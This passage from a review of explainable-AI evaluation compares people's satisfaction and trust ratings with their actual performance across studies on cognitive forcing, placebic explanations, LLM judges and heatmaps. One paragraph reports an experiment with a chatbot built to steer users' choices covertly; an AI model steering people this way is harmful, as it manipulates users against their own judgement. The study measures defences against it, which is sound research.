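People who trusted and liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which fits the 2020 result. But average trust did not differ significantly between the designs with forcing (3.72) and those without (3.91), so the paper's summary that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most is a bit strong.

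The pattern is clearer among people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements among these participants from 2% to 11%, but it also lowered their trust from 3.89 to 3.56. Other participants had a smaller, non-significant gain, from 3% to 6%, and their trust didn't change.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest that predicting an AI's answer is a strong form of forcing, and that tests that ask for this prediction will therefore make explanations look better than they are in use. This partly supports the effort account, though participants rated the task no more difficult with forcing than without it.

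Making people choose an answer before they see the AI's suggestion has had mixed results since. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right, but also 34% of the time when it was wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Warnings at the moment of steering reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the share was 63.0%, not significantly different from having no warning. The paper also cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

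### Simplified tasks and real ones

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both food experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same main results, but there seems to be no independent replication. The closest support comes from studies in other settings.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that even professionals doing their own job can be working on a simplified task. In an earlier study, Jesus and colleagues asked three fraud analysts to check online purchases and found that explanations made them more accurate. Half of those purchases were fraudulent, and the researchers counted every mistake equally.

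Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts and gave them new purchases. This time 15% were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work, and the analysts could pass a difficult case to a senior colleague. The researchers measured success by money:

percent dollar regret = 1 − (realised revenue / possible revenue)

Approving a large order on a stolen card now counted as a much worse error than blocking a small honest order. Under these conditions, the researchers found no evidence that the explanations helped. They had changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change removed the benefit, and they may have missed a small one. But a company that had relied on the first study might have paid for explanations that did not increase its revenue.

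The food study's second experiment was also simplified. It used a simulated AI and lay people, who faced no consequences for wrong answers. Its results might not hold for dietitians using a real system, just as the first experiment's results did not hold for the crowdworkers who made their own decisions.

Simplified tasks are still worth running because real ones are expensive. Baer and colleagues defend prediction tests as a minimum requirement but accept that success in them may not carry over to decisions. Rong and colleagues ask for simplified tasks that researchers have checked against real ones. For the food study, that would mean comparing many types of explanation in both experiments to see whether their ranking stayed the same. With only two types, a simplified task has an even chance of picking the better one by luck.

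### What the ratings still tell us

A preference rating is some evidence of whether people would choose to use a system. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos worry that people will avoid designs that make them think, and people who switch off an explanation can't benefit from it. But participants in these studies couldn't switch off the explanations, so their ratings measure only intentions. Researchers could let participants choose the type of explanation for the last few questions and see whether their choices match their ratings.

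Trust ratings also partly predict whether people will follow an AI's advice. In the carbohydrate study, people with higher trust were more likely to accept the AI's wrong choice of ingredient. In *AI Watchdog*, people who trusted AI more also followed more of the chatbot's steering, though the correlation was only 0.22. High trust is therefore a good result only if a separate test shows that people can still reject bad advice. Explanations often don't help them do that. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

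Preference and performance sometimes agree. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 people used explanations in words, maps of important features, and decision trees. They preferred words to maps and also performed better with words. But they made fewer consecutive mistakes with decision trees, which they liked less than words. People who preferred maps didn't perform best with them, so letting each person pick a favourite would not have been a good way to improve performance.

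Ratings and performance may differ partly because people don't know how well they are doing. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the unreliable one 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

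Participants in the second food experiment apparently got no feedback either, so they had little chance to notice that they missed more mistakes with the lists. Researchers could ask for ratings twice, before and after showing people their results with each type of explanation. If the preference for lists then disappeared, the first ratings would have reflected how the explanations felt to use, and the second ratings would be a better guide to which type to build.

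## Explanations without content: retirement advice and energy forecasts

In the food study, example plates and ingredient lists both gave people information about the meal. Other researchers have tested whether content affects ratings by using placebic explanations, which contain no useful information.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found that people were equally satisfied with an AI adviser whether its explanations were useful or placebic, although they made better choices after the useful ones. This result is clearer for some ratings than for others. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report a similar pattern for confidence, but language models did all the reading and judging in their experiments, so the result is weak evidence about people.

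### From a photocopier to a diet app

The placebo comparison goes back to Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a university photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a bare request, 93% agreed if the researcher added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed if the reason was "because I'm in a rush". When the favour was big, the empty reason made no difference.

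The evidence for this famous result is limited. Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, notes that the small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each. Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result, though it used different requests.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea of explanations without content to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Both kinds of explanation raised most trust ratings. Four people in each group that saw explanations chose the salad the app recommended, while nobody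 in the group without explanations did. Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing new explanations with placebic ones as well as with none.

Groups of ten are too small to show that placebic explanations work as well as real ones, and the responses to one question weakly suggest that they don't. After real explanations, six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three after placebic ones.

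Later results are mixed. Rong and colleagues found that explanations increased trust in only about half of the studies that compared them with no explanation or a placebo. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether Eurovision songs had won, and fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations. The explanations in these last two studies could give people a reason to doubt the AI, as a heatmap does when it highlights the wrong part of a picture. An explanation like "the algorithm needs it" gives people nothing to object to.

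### Choosing when to claim Social Security

Americans can start drawing Social Security, the public pension, at any age from 62 to 70. Waiting raises each monthly payment but leaves fewer years to collect. Shymanski and colleagues recruited 189 people on Prolific and divided them into three groups of 63. Each participant saw the ages, lifespans and benefit amounts of fictional individuals and couples, and tried to choose the claiming ages that would bring in the most money.

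Participants had ten practice cases and then ten test cases. After each case, everybody saw the best ages and how far off their own choices had been. During practice, two of the groups also received messages that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an "AI agent".

For a single person who should claim at 70, the placebic message was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." This added nothing, because participants could already see the answer. The useful message was that this retiree "has a long lifespan, so they should file later to increase their monthly payments", which gave participants a rule they could apply to the next case.

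| Average error, in years | Useful | Placebic | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 2.95 | 3.36 | 3.23 |
| Test | 2.52 | 3.05 | 2.87 |

The useful explanations beat the placebic ones in the test (p = 0.0025). But their advantage over no explanation was 0.35 years, or about four months, and was not significant (p = 0.073). About a third of the gap between useful and placebic explanations arose because the placebic group did slightly worse than the group with no explanation, which may be chance. A study that compared useful explanations only with a placebo would have made them look better than they were.

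The group given useful explanations was also 0.41 years ahead of the placebic group during practice. The explanations may have started to help after the first case, or this group may have been better at the task to begin with. Testing both groups on a few cases before the first explanation would have shown which.

The group without explanations was hard to beat because its members saw the right ages after every case and could work out for themselves that people with long lives should wait. None of the explanations taught the task very well, either. An average error of 2.52 years is still poor, because someone who chose 66 every time could never be more than four years off.

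The useful explanations looked better when Shymanski and colleagues measured performance by the bonus people earned in the test. Each choice earned a share of the maximum bonus:

share of bonus = 1 − (error in years / 4), with a minimum of 0

Suppose two people each make two choices and are off by three years on average. The one who is three years off both times earns 25% of the bonus, while the one who is exactly right once and six years off the other time earns 50%. The group given useful explanations earned more of the bonus than both the placebic group (p = 0.0075) and the group with no explanations (p = 0.036). The useful rule may have helped people get more cases nearly right without preventing large errors on the others.

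### What the satisfaction ratings measured

After the test, participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. Satisfaction with the agent was almost identical in the useful and placebic groups, differing by about 0.05 points based on the reported statistics.

The true difference could be larger than the small one measured, so Shymanski and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference beyond a chosen margin. They chose a margin of half a point, and the result just passed (p = 0.048). It would have failed with a margin of 0.4.

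The wording of the questions matters more. Two of the three statements about the agent were about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent." A helpful message about pension rules isn't necessarily more enjoyable than an empty one.

Three other statements covered explanatory power, including whether the explanations gave "helpful insight to solve future scenarios". The useful explanations scored roughly 0.4 points higher on these than the placebic ones. The difference was not significant (p = 0.091), but a study of this size had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect that big. An equivalence test didn't establish that people rated the two types equally, either. Shymanski and colleagues have good evidence against judging explanations by how much people enjoyed the agent, but weaker evidence against asking people whether an explanation helped.

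They also expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but the placebic group was not significantly more satisfied (p = 0.61). This comparison uses satisfaction with the practice section because the group with no explanations had no agent to rate.

Participants with lower test error tended to report more satisfaction with the practice section (correlation −0.39) and to rate explanatory power higher (−0.32), but test error was barely correlated with satisfaction with the agent (−0.07). Shymanski and colleagues infer that the first two ratings depended more on people's own success than on the type of explanation. This is plausible because participants saw their errors and bonuses throughout the test and filled in the survey afterwards, so those who had just earned a good bonus might have given the explanations some of the credit.

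The same correlation could appear if the ratings were accurate. Some people may have understood the useful explanations better, therefore done better in the test, and correctly reported that the explanations had helped. Looking at the placebic group separately could distinguish these accounts, since its explanations contained nothing helpful. If its best performers also gave high ratings for explanatory power, they were crediting explanations that had not helped them. But Shymanski and colleagues report only one correlation for the two groups combined. Another check would be to have half of the participants rate the explanations before the test.

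### Forks and pins

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, compared useful and placebic explanations in chess. Workers on MTurk solved puzzles that involved forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. During practice, an agent recommended moves. For one puzzle, the placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous," and the useful one was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

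Each puzzle attempt got a score for both speed and accuracy:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Two moves in 50 seconds and four moves in 25 seconds both score 0.1, so a fast guesser can match someone slower and more careful.

In the test, the average score was 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after placebic ones and 0.110 after none. As with Social Security, scores were significantly higher after useful explanations than after placebic ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than after none. Ratings of the practice section, the agent and the explanations' power didn't differ significantly between groups. Useful explanations tended to get lower ratings for explanatory power, the opposite of what happened with Social Security.

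The chess results are less reliable. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken over five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This removes careless attempts but also attempts by people who tried and failed, which would improve the results for an explanation that left people unable to solve the puzzle. The interface may also have affected the ratings. The rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, and the researchers suspect this annoyed people.

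The two studies support the claim that satisfaction ratings can fail to distinguish an explanation that teaches something from one that doesn't. Neither study found that placebic explanations made people more satisfied than no explanation did.

### Energy forecasts with language models as readers

Lukassen and colleagues applied the placebo test to explanations written by language models. They trained a model to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, mainly from its use in the previous seven weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained 60 forecasts, based on SHAP scores, which measure how much each input affected a forecast. In an earlier study, explanations written this way had scored over 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

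The same two language models then made all 2,730 judgements in the paper, in place of human readers.

In the placebo experiment, the judges saw a forecast, its inputs, its SHAP scores, and the forecasting model's usual accuracy. They estimated which of four ranges the forecast's percentage error fell into and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The placebo was a written explanation of a different week's forecast.

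| Written explanation | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Real | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| From another week | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but this task could hardly have shown a benefit. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 were off by 5% to 15%, so a judge who always chose that range would have scored 0.483, better than any condition in the table. Explanations of why a model made a forecast also give little information about how wrong the forecast is.

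Accuracy also varied a good deal between experiments. In another experiment, the judges had what seems to be the same information about the same 60 weeks, and their accuracy was 0.417 without a written explanation and 0.392 with one. The real explanations appeared to lower accuracy slightly in this experiment, although they appeared to raise it slightly in the other.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. Real explanations raised it significantly (p = 0.002), but the effect of mismatched ones was borderline (p = 0.051) and about 60% as large. The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12), but that doesn't show that they had the same effect. The other experiment gives the conclusion little support. Adding the SHAP scores and accuracy figures raised confidence from 3.33 to 3.81. Then adding a written explanation raised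 it only to 3.92, and this further increase was not significant.

A mismatched explanation is also an odd placebo because it makes specific claims that may be false for the week in question, and a careful reader could catch the errors by checking the SHAP scores. Shymanski and colleagues treat random or false explanations as separate from placebic ones and generally unsuitable as a baseline. A sentence such as "the model calculated this forecast from past electricity use" would be closer to their placebic messages.

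Written explanations made no significant difference in two further tasks. In one, judges predicted how the forecast would move when three inputs changed (0.579 correct with explanations, 0.533 without). In the other, they estimated errors after studying five worked examples (0.405 with, 0.364 without). The margins of error are wide enough that the explanations could have more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, so these results don't rule out a benefit.

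### Forecasts from false data

The clearest effect appeared when Lukassen and colleagues fed the forecasting model false data. They made recent electricity use look very low in cold seasons and very high in warm ones, so the forecasts followed from the inputs but were wrong about the household. The language models wrote new explanations for these forecasts and generally described the strange inputs as if they made sense. The judges then said whether each forecast was reliable.

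| | No written explanation | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False data: judged unreliable | 30% | 15% |
| Normal data: judged unreliable | 5% | 1.7% |

Written explanations halved the share of bad forecasts that the judges caught, an effect Lukassen and colleagues describe as false reassurance.

The second row suggests a different account of that fall. With explanations, the judges also raised fewer false alarms, so they may have become less willing to call anything unreliable while remaining just as able to tell good forecasts from bad ones. Signal detection theory separates these with a measure called d′:

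d′ = z(share of bad forecasts flagged) − z(share of good forecasts flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. d′ is about 1.1 both with and without explanations. This estimate is rough because there were only ten false alarms altogether, but the explanations seem to have made the judges more inclined to answer "reliable" by default.

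That is still harmful if nobody else checks the forecasts, but the possible fix is different. If readers can still tell which forecasts look worse, a designer could ask them how likely each one is to be wrong and send those rated most likely to an expert. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing people a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation. That would help with either problem.

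### How well language models stand in for people

Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only analogous to human behaviour. They think the harm could be greater with people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing, but they have no data on this. The large number of judgements also comes from only two language models, so it can show how those two respond to many forecasts but not how much readers differ.

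Other researchers have tested language models as substitutes for human participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven models to repeat a study of counterfactual and causal explanations, and reproduced most of its conclusions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tried 14 models on versions of five human studies. The models' rankings of the explanations had an average correlation of 0.65 with the rankings from the human results. The correlation for GPT-4o, one of the judges of the energy forecasts, was 0.62. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.71 and Claude 4.8 Opus had 0.61.

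These figures are less reassuring than they look because three of the five studies had only three conditions to rank, and a random ranking of three conditions has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. GPT-4o's correlation was exactly 0.5 in two of those three studies.

Kenny and colleagues explain that a model should rank two explanations correctly when its errors on them differ by less than the true gap between them. Suppose people get 60% right with one explanation and 70% with another, while a model gets 85% and 90%. The model is 25 points too high on the first and 20 on the second, but it still ranks them correctly because those errors differ by only five points and the true gap is ten. If people had scored 60% and 63%, the same errors would have reversed the order. Language models are therefore most useful for finding large differences between very different explanations, and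 are unreliable for gaps as small as those in the placebo experiment.

A model can also do a task so well without explanations that they have little room to help. This happened when Kenny and colleagues had models identify people's professions from the biographies in Chen and colleagues' study.

Agreement between model and human ratings varies with the quality being rated. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings of four text explanations on eight qualities with those of 48 people. Across all 32 average ratings, the correlation was 0.693. But this figure would be high even if the model's ratings didn't distinguish between the explanations, as long as the model and the people both rated, say, clarity higher than transparency. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, though neither extreme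 means much with only four explanations.

GPT-5.4 also rated faithfulness. Its ratings were almost unrelated to the results of a removal test (−0.127), as one would expect from a rater that can't run the model.

Language models and people tend to agree more on questions with a checkable answer. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), language models and 12 people judged explanations of software failures. They mostly agreed on whether an explanation gave the cause and a way to act on it, but agreed much less on whether it was brief enough, with the models being more lenient. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between models and people for whether an explanation identified the right task, but 0.48 for whether the plan for testing it was sound. People also agreed less with each other about the plans.

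How well language models agree with people also depends on the subject. Models matched the majority view of human raters on 60 explanations of forecasts in *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), which is encouraging for the energy study. But in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models reached at best fair agreement with a lawyer about which passages justified a court's decision, and 30 documents were too few to be sure of even that.

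*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence for placebo tests. People preferred explanations whose claims about the user's tastes and the system's workings could not have been true, while language models preferred explanations based on the user's actual history. Both rated longer explanations higher, but people disagreed with each other far more than the models did. A panel of language models could therefore miss the appeal of an empty explanation, and would understate how much people's responses to it vary.

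Asking a model to play a particular person doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that two simulated users who start with the same description can start to behave like different people once they see different versions of a system. If a technical explanation makes the model act like a more expert reader, comparing it with a simpler explanation partly compares two different readers. Describing the simulated person in more detail at the start reduces the problem.

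Language models can still help narrow down what to test on people. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to run prediction tests on a scale that would be impractical with human participants, and to find results worth a human study. The false-data experiment is a good candidate for such a study because its effect was large. If each person judged one bad forecast, about 120 people with a written explanation and 120 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15% in the share who report the error. Each person should also judge a normal forecast, so that the researchers can tell whether explanations make people worse at spotting errors or just less willing to report them.

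## Time series: predicting the AI, stating its rule and rating the explanation

Shymanski and colleagues compared people's ratings of retirement advice with the choices they made after receiving it. Baer and colleagues measured how well each of 200 people predicted an AI's decisions, whether they could describe its rule, and how they rated its explanations. All three measures tended to be higher when the explanations were accurate, but the same person often scored high on one and low on another. About half of the people who predicted the AI well could not name its rule. In a group that predicted hardly better than chance, more than a third said they understood the AI.

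### A peak or valley hidden in noise

Each participant saw a time series, a line of 200 points, and predicted whether the AI would put it in class A or class B. The researchers built each line from a random walk, in which every point is a small random step from the last. They then added a 30-point-wide peak for class A or valley for class B at a random place. The random walk has peaks and valleys of a similar size, so people could not easily see which one had been added.

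The explanation was a heatmap over the line. For one group, it lay over the added peak or valley. For the other three, the researchers moved it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area still covered that spot.

Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where to look, so people had to see for themselves whether the line went up or down there. This precaution matters in forward simulation because an explanation can leak the AI's output. If the heatmap were red for class A and blue for class B, people could predict every answer without learning anything about how the AI works.

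The study didn't use a real AI, because making an explanation exactly 70% correct requires knowing the fully correct one, and nobody knows that for a trained neural network. The abstract task also stops people from using their own knowledge to make predictions, which they did in the belief-bias study. The drawback is that real explanation methods may go wrong in other ways, for example by scattering colour over the whole line.

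Participants completed 20 training trials, in which they saw the AI's answer after each prediction, and then 20 test trials without feedback. Half of the lines belonged to each class, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5.

### How well people predicted the AI

| Heatmap correctness | People | Average test accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
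| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 0.066, but the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017. This is unfortunate for developers, because real explanation methods could differ by about that much. Scores varied more than the researchers had planned for, and a study would need about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.066.

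Baer and colleagues found no meaningful further drop in accuracy between the 70% and 55% groups, defining a meaningful drop as 0.10, or two more errors in 20 trials. They suggest a threshold above 70%, below which extra errors in the explanation make little difference. But accuracy in the 70% group was only 0.044 above chance, so it could not have dropped by 0.10 even if everyone in the 55% group was guessing. Ruling out such a drop is therefore weak evidence for a threshold.

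The averages also don't show that participants fell into two clusters. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many others were near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the heatmap seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to use it, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

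A heatmap that is 70% correct still covers most of the peak or valley, so someone who already knew the rule could probably have used the heatmap fairly often. The displaced heatmaps may have mainly stopped people from learning the rule. During training, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above chance, which it did by the seventh trial. Researchers could test whether learning was the problem by telling half of the participants the rule before they start.

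### Naming the rule

After the test, participants wrote down what pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders marked each answer correct if it mentioned peaks or valleys in a particular place, incorrect if it named something else, such as the overall trend, and "none" if it gave no pattern. They agreed on 173 of the 200 answers (kappa 0.745) and settled the rest by discussion.

With fully correct heatmaps, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule also got at least 16 predictions right. But 11 of the 23 people who predicted that well did not name the rule; nine gave a wrong one and two gave none.

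Luck can't explain those 11 people's scores. A guesser has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so we would expect fewer than one such score among 51 people. The 11 had almost certainly learned to use the shape of the line under the heatmap.

Participants may still have had the wrong mental model of the AI. Someone could learn to answer "A" whenever the line bulges upwards under the red area, but see this as a trick for reading the heatmap and believe the AI looks at the trend of the whole line. That person would do well on forward simulation but might be wrong about what change would alter the AI's decision.

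Alternatively, they may have had the right idea but been unable to put it into words. Abstract shapes are hard to describe, and an answer about an upward trend in the red part could be a clumsy description of a peak. To find out, researchers could ask people to choose the AI's rule from a list or draw a line that the AI would put in class A. Someone who had the right idea but couldn't describe it should be able to do either.

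Written answers can also overstate how well people understand the rule. With heatmaps that were 85% correct, nine of the 17 people who named the rule got fewer than 16 predictions right. Baer and colleagues note that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct even if the writer hadn't fully understood the rule.

The comments also showed a problem that the accuracy scores could not. Across the four groups, 23 people described the heatmap but not the line, writing, for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas". Some of them may not have realised that the heatmap was meant to show them where to look. Better instructions might help them in a way that a more faithful heatmap wouldn't.

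### Ratings that agreed with each other

Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire that Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) recommend to researchers in *Measures for explainable AI*. It measures how well people feel they understand a system, which may differ from how well they actually understand it.

The five ratings had correlations of 0.65 to 0.83 with each other. Even if every pair had a correlation of only 0.65, Cronbach's alpha would be 0.90, which is excellent. But no rating had an average correlation above 0.24 with prediction accuracy across the groups. The questionnaire was therefore reliable, but it was not a valid measure of whether people could predict the AI.

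Baer and colleagues describe the scale as widely used but say nobody has properly tested its validity. This may be slightly too harsh, since Hoffman and colleagues drew on psychometric evaluations of their own. Either way, a high score is not good evidence that people can predict what the AI will do.

Other questionnaires may do better. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how people work with AI agents, used factor analysis to build a scale covering transparency, usability and simulatability (whether people feel able to predict the AI). Scores on this scale correlated with performance, but the researchers chose the factors after seeing the answers, so the scale needs testing on new people. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues) presents a validated scale, but it measures how well people understand the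 features in a table, not the explanation as a whole.

The ratings in the time-series study were more useful for comparing groups. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 59% and 37% only about 3% of the time. A developer could have picked the right heatmaps by comparing these ratings, but might have thought 37% was a good result after testing only the worst heatmaps.

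### When ratings followed accuracy

The correlation between ratings and accuracy was weak on average, but it differed between the groups. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most were near zero. Baer and colleagues then split the group with fully correct heatmaps by accuracy. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.33 among people who got at least 16 predictions right, and between −0.15 and 0.10 among the rest.

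If this pattern is real, ratings are least informative when an explanation fails, which is when researchers most need a warning. People with a misleading explanation could not tell whether they understood the AI, and neither could people who failed to learn from a good one. Researchers working with a real AI can't check whether an explanation is fully correct, so they wouldn't know whether to trust the ratings. The pattern could help explain why ratings match performance in some studies but not others.

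However, the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis of small groups. With 23 people, a correlation has to be about 0.41 to be significant, and none of the correlations for the good predictors was that high. The difference between the groups is also uncertain. With two groups of 51 people, a gap as large as the one between correlations of 0.35 and 0.05 would appear by chance about one time in eight.

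The groups with worse heatmaps also gave the ratings very little to correlate with. If everyone simply guesses, scores on 20 trials will have a standard deviation of 0.112 from luck alone. The actual figures at 70% and 55% correctness were barely higher. A standard formula called KR-21 gives a rough estimate of how reliable the scores were:

reliability = k/(k − 1) × (1 − m(1 − m) / (k × s²))

Here k is the number of trials, m is the average accuracy and s is the standard deviation. Reliability was about 0.85 with fully correct heatmaps, 0.67 at 85% correctness, 0.29 at 70% and 0.21 at 55%. If ratings had a true correlation of 0.4 with ability in every group, the observed correlations would be about 0.37, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.18, even with perfectly reliable ratings. Much of the decline could therefore happen without any change in how well people judge their own understanding.

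This doesn't explain the result at 85%, where the accuracy scores were fairly reliable but most of the correlations were already near zero. A larger study at that level, with more test trials per person, would be the best check on whether ratings stop working when explanations are slightly wrong.

### Heatmaps on photographs

Earlier studies with real image classifiers also found that automatic scores poorly predicted what people could do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for a different version of forward simulation. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps during the test keeps them from leaking the classifier's outputs and shows what people have learned, but it doesn't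 show how much a heatmap helps while people can see it.

Colin and colleagues scored each explanation method against a group that had trained without heatmaps:

utility = accuracy after training with heatmaps / accuracy after training without heatmaps

In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. After the last training session, people who had trained without heatmaps correctly predicted 62.9% of its outputs, and people who had used the Grad-CAM method predicted 84.1%. In the second task, on two families of leaves, three of the six methods helped significantly. None helped in the third, where the classifier often confused two species of fox. The saliency method tied for worst on the huskies and for best on the leaves.

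A removal test did not predict which methods would be useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know what matters in a region as well as where the region is. If a heatmap highlights a fox's ear, for example, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier is using its shape or colour. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, but this finding relies heavily on differences between three tasks. The fully correct heatmaps in the time-series study also showed only where to look, which may be one reason more than half of the people who saw them got fewer than 16 predictions right.

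Another group in the study by Colin and colleagues saw a placebo heatmap, which marked visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the classifier. Its utility was 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 in the three tasks, where 1 means no effect. The benefits of the real heatmaps therefore didn't come from people paying more attention when shown any heatmap.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier's label was right. They compared people's accuracy with three scores for how well a heatmap matched a box that annotators had drawn around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. People often made the right judgement even when the heatmap missed the object, because they could see the object themselves. Some image and heatmap pairs had as few as two viewers, so noise may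 also have lowered the correlations.

All three scores use the annotators' boxes as the correct explanations, so a heatmap that accurately showed that the husky classifier relies on snow would score badly. The study by Nguyen and colleagues is therefore evidence against scoring heatmaps by how well they agree with annotators, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

Their study also had a comparison group that saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most noticeable object without using the classifier. On photographs of many kinds of objects, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% and 73.9% for the groups with real explanations and 72.4% for people who saw only the label and the classifier's confidence. On dog breeds, one of the real explanation methods lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%.

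### Ratings that matched performance

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues found that ratings did match performance. They showed people parts of photographs covering 5% of the image and hid the rest. Two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, had selected some of these parts as the most important to a neural network. In the harder of two experiments, 24 people judged whether each part matched a label such as "windmill". Afterwards, 32 people from the two experiments rated how well each part showed its category on a scale from 1 to 10.

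| Type of photograph | Errors, Grad-CAM | Errors, XRAI | Rating, Grad-CAM | Rating, XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 15.0% | 7.5% | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | 6.0% | 16.2% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Landscapes | 15.0% | 19.4% | 7.0 | 5.7 |

The method with fewer errors got the higher rating for every type of photograph, although the difference in errors for landscapes was not significant.

The raters had several advantages over people in the time-series study. They could see what they were judging, with the right label beside it, and had just done the task themselves. Each rater also rated all 240 image parts. People in the time-series study had to judge how well they understood a hidden rule without knowing how they had done on the test.

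But the raters couldn't tell what would help the network. Müller and colleagues also tested parts that people had selected, either by drawing around the important area or by looking at it while their eyes were tracked. People recognised objects about equally well from both, but the network's top five guesses included the right category for 80% of the drawn parts and only 35% of those based on eye movements.

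### Self-rated understanding before and after a test

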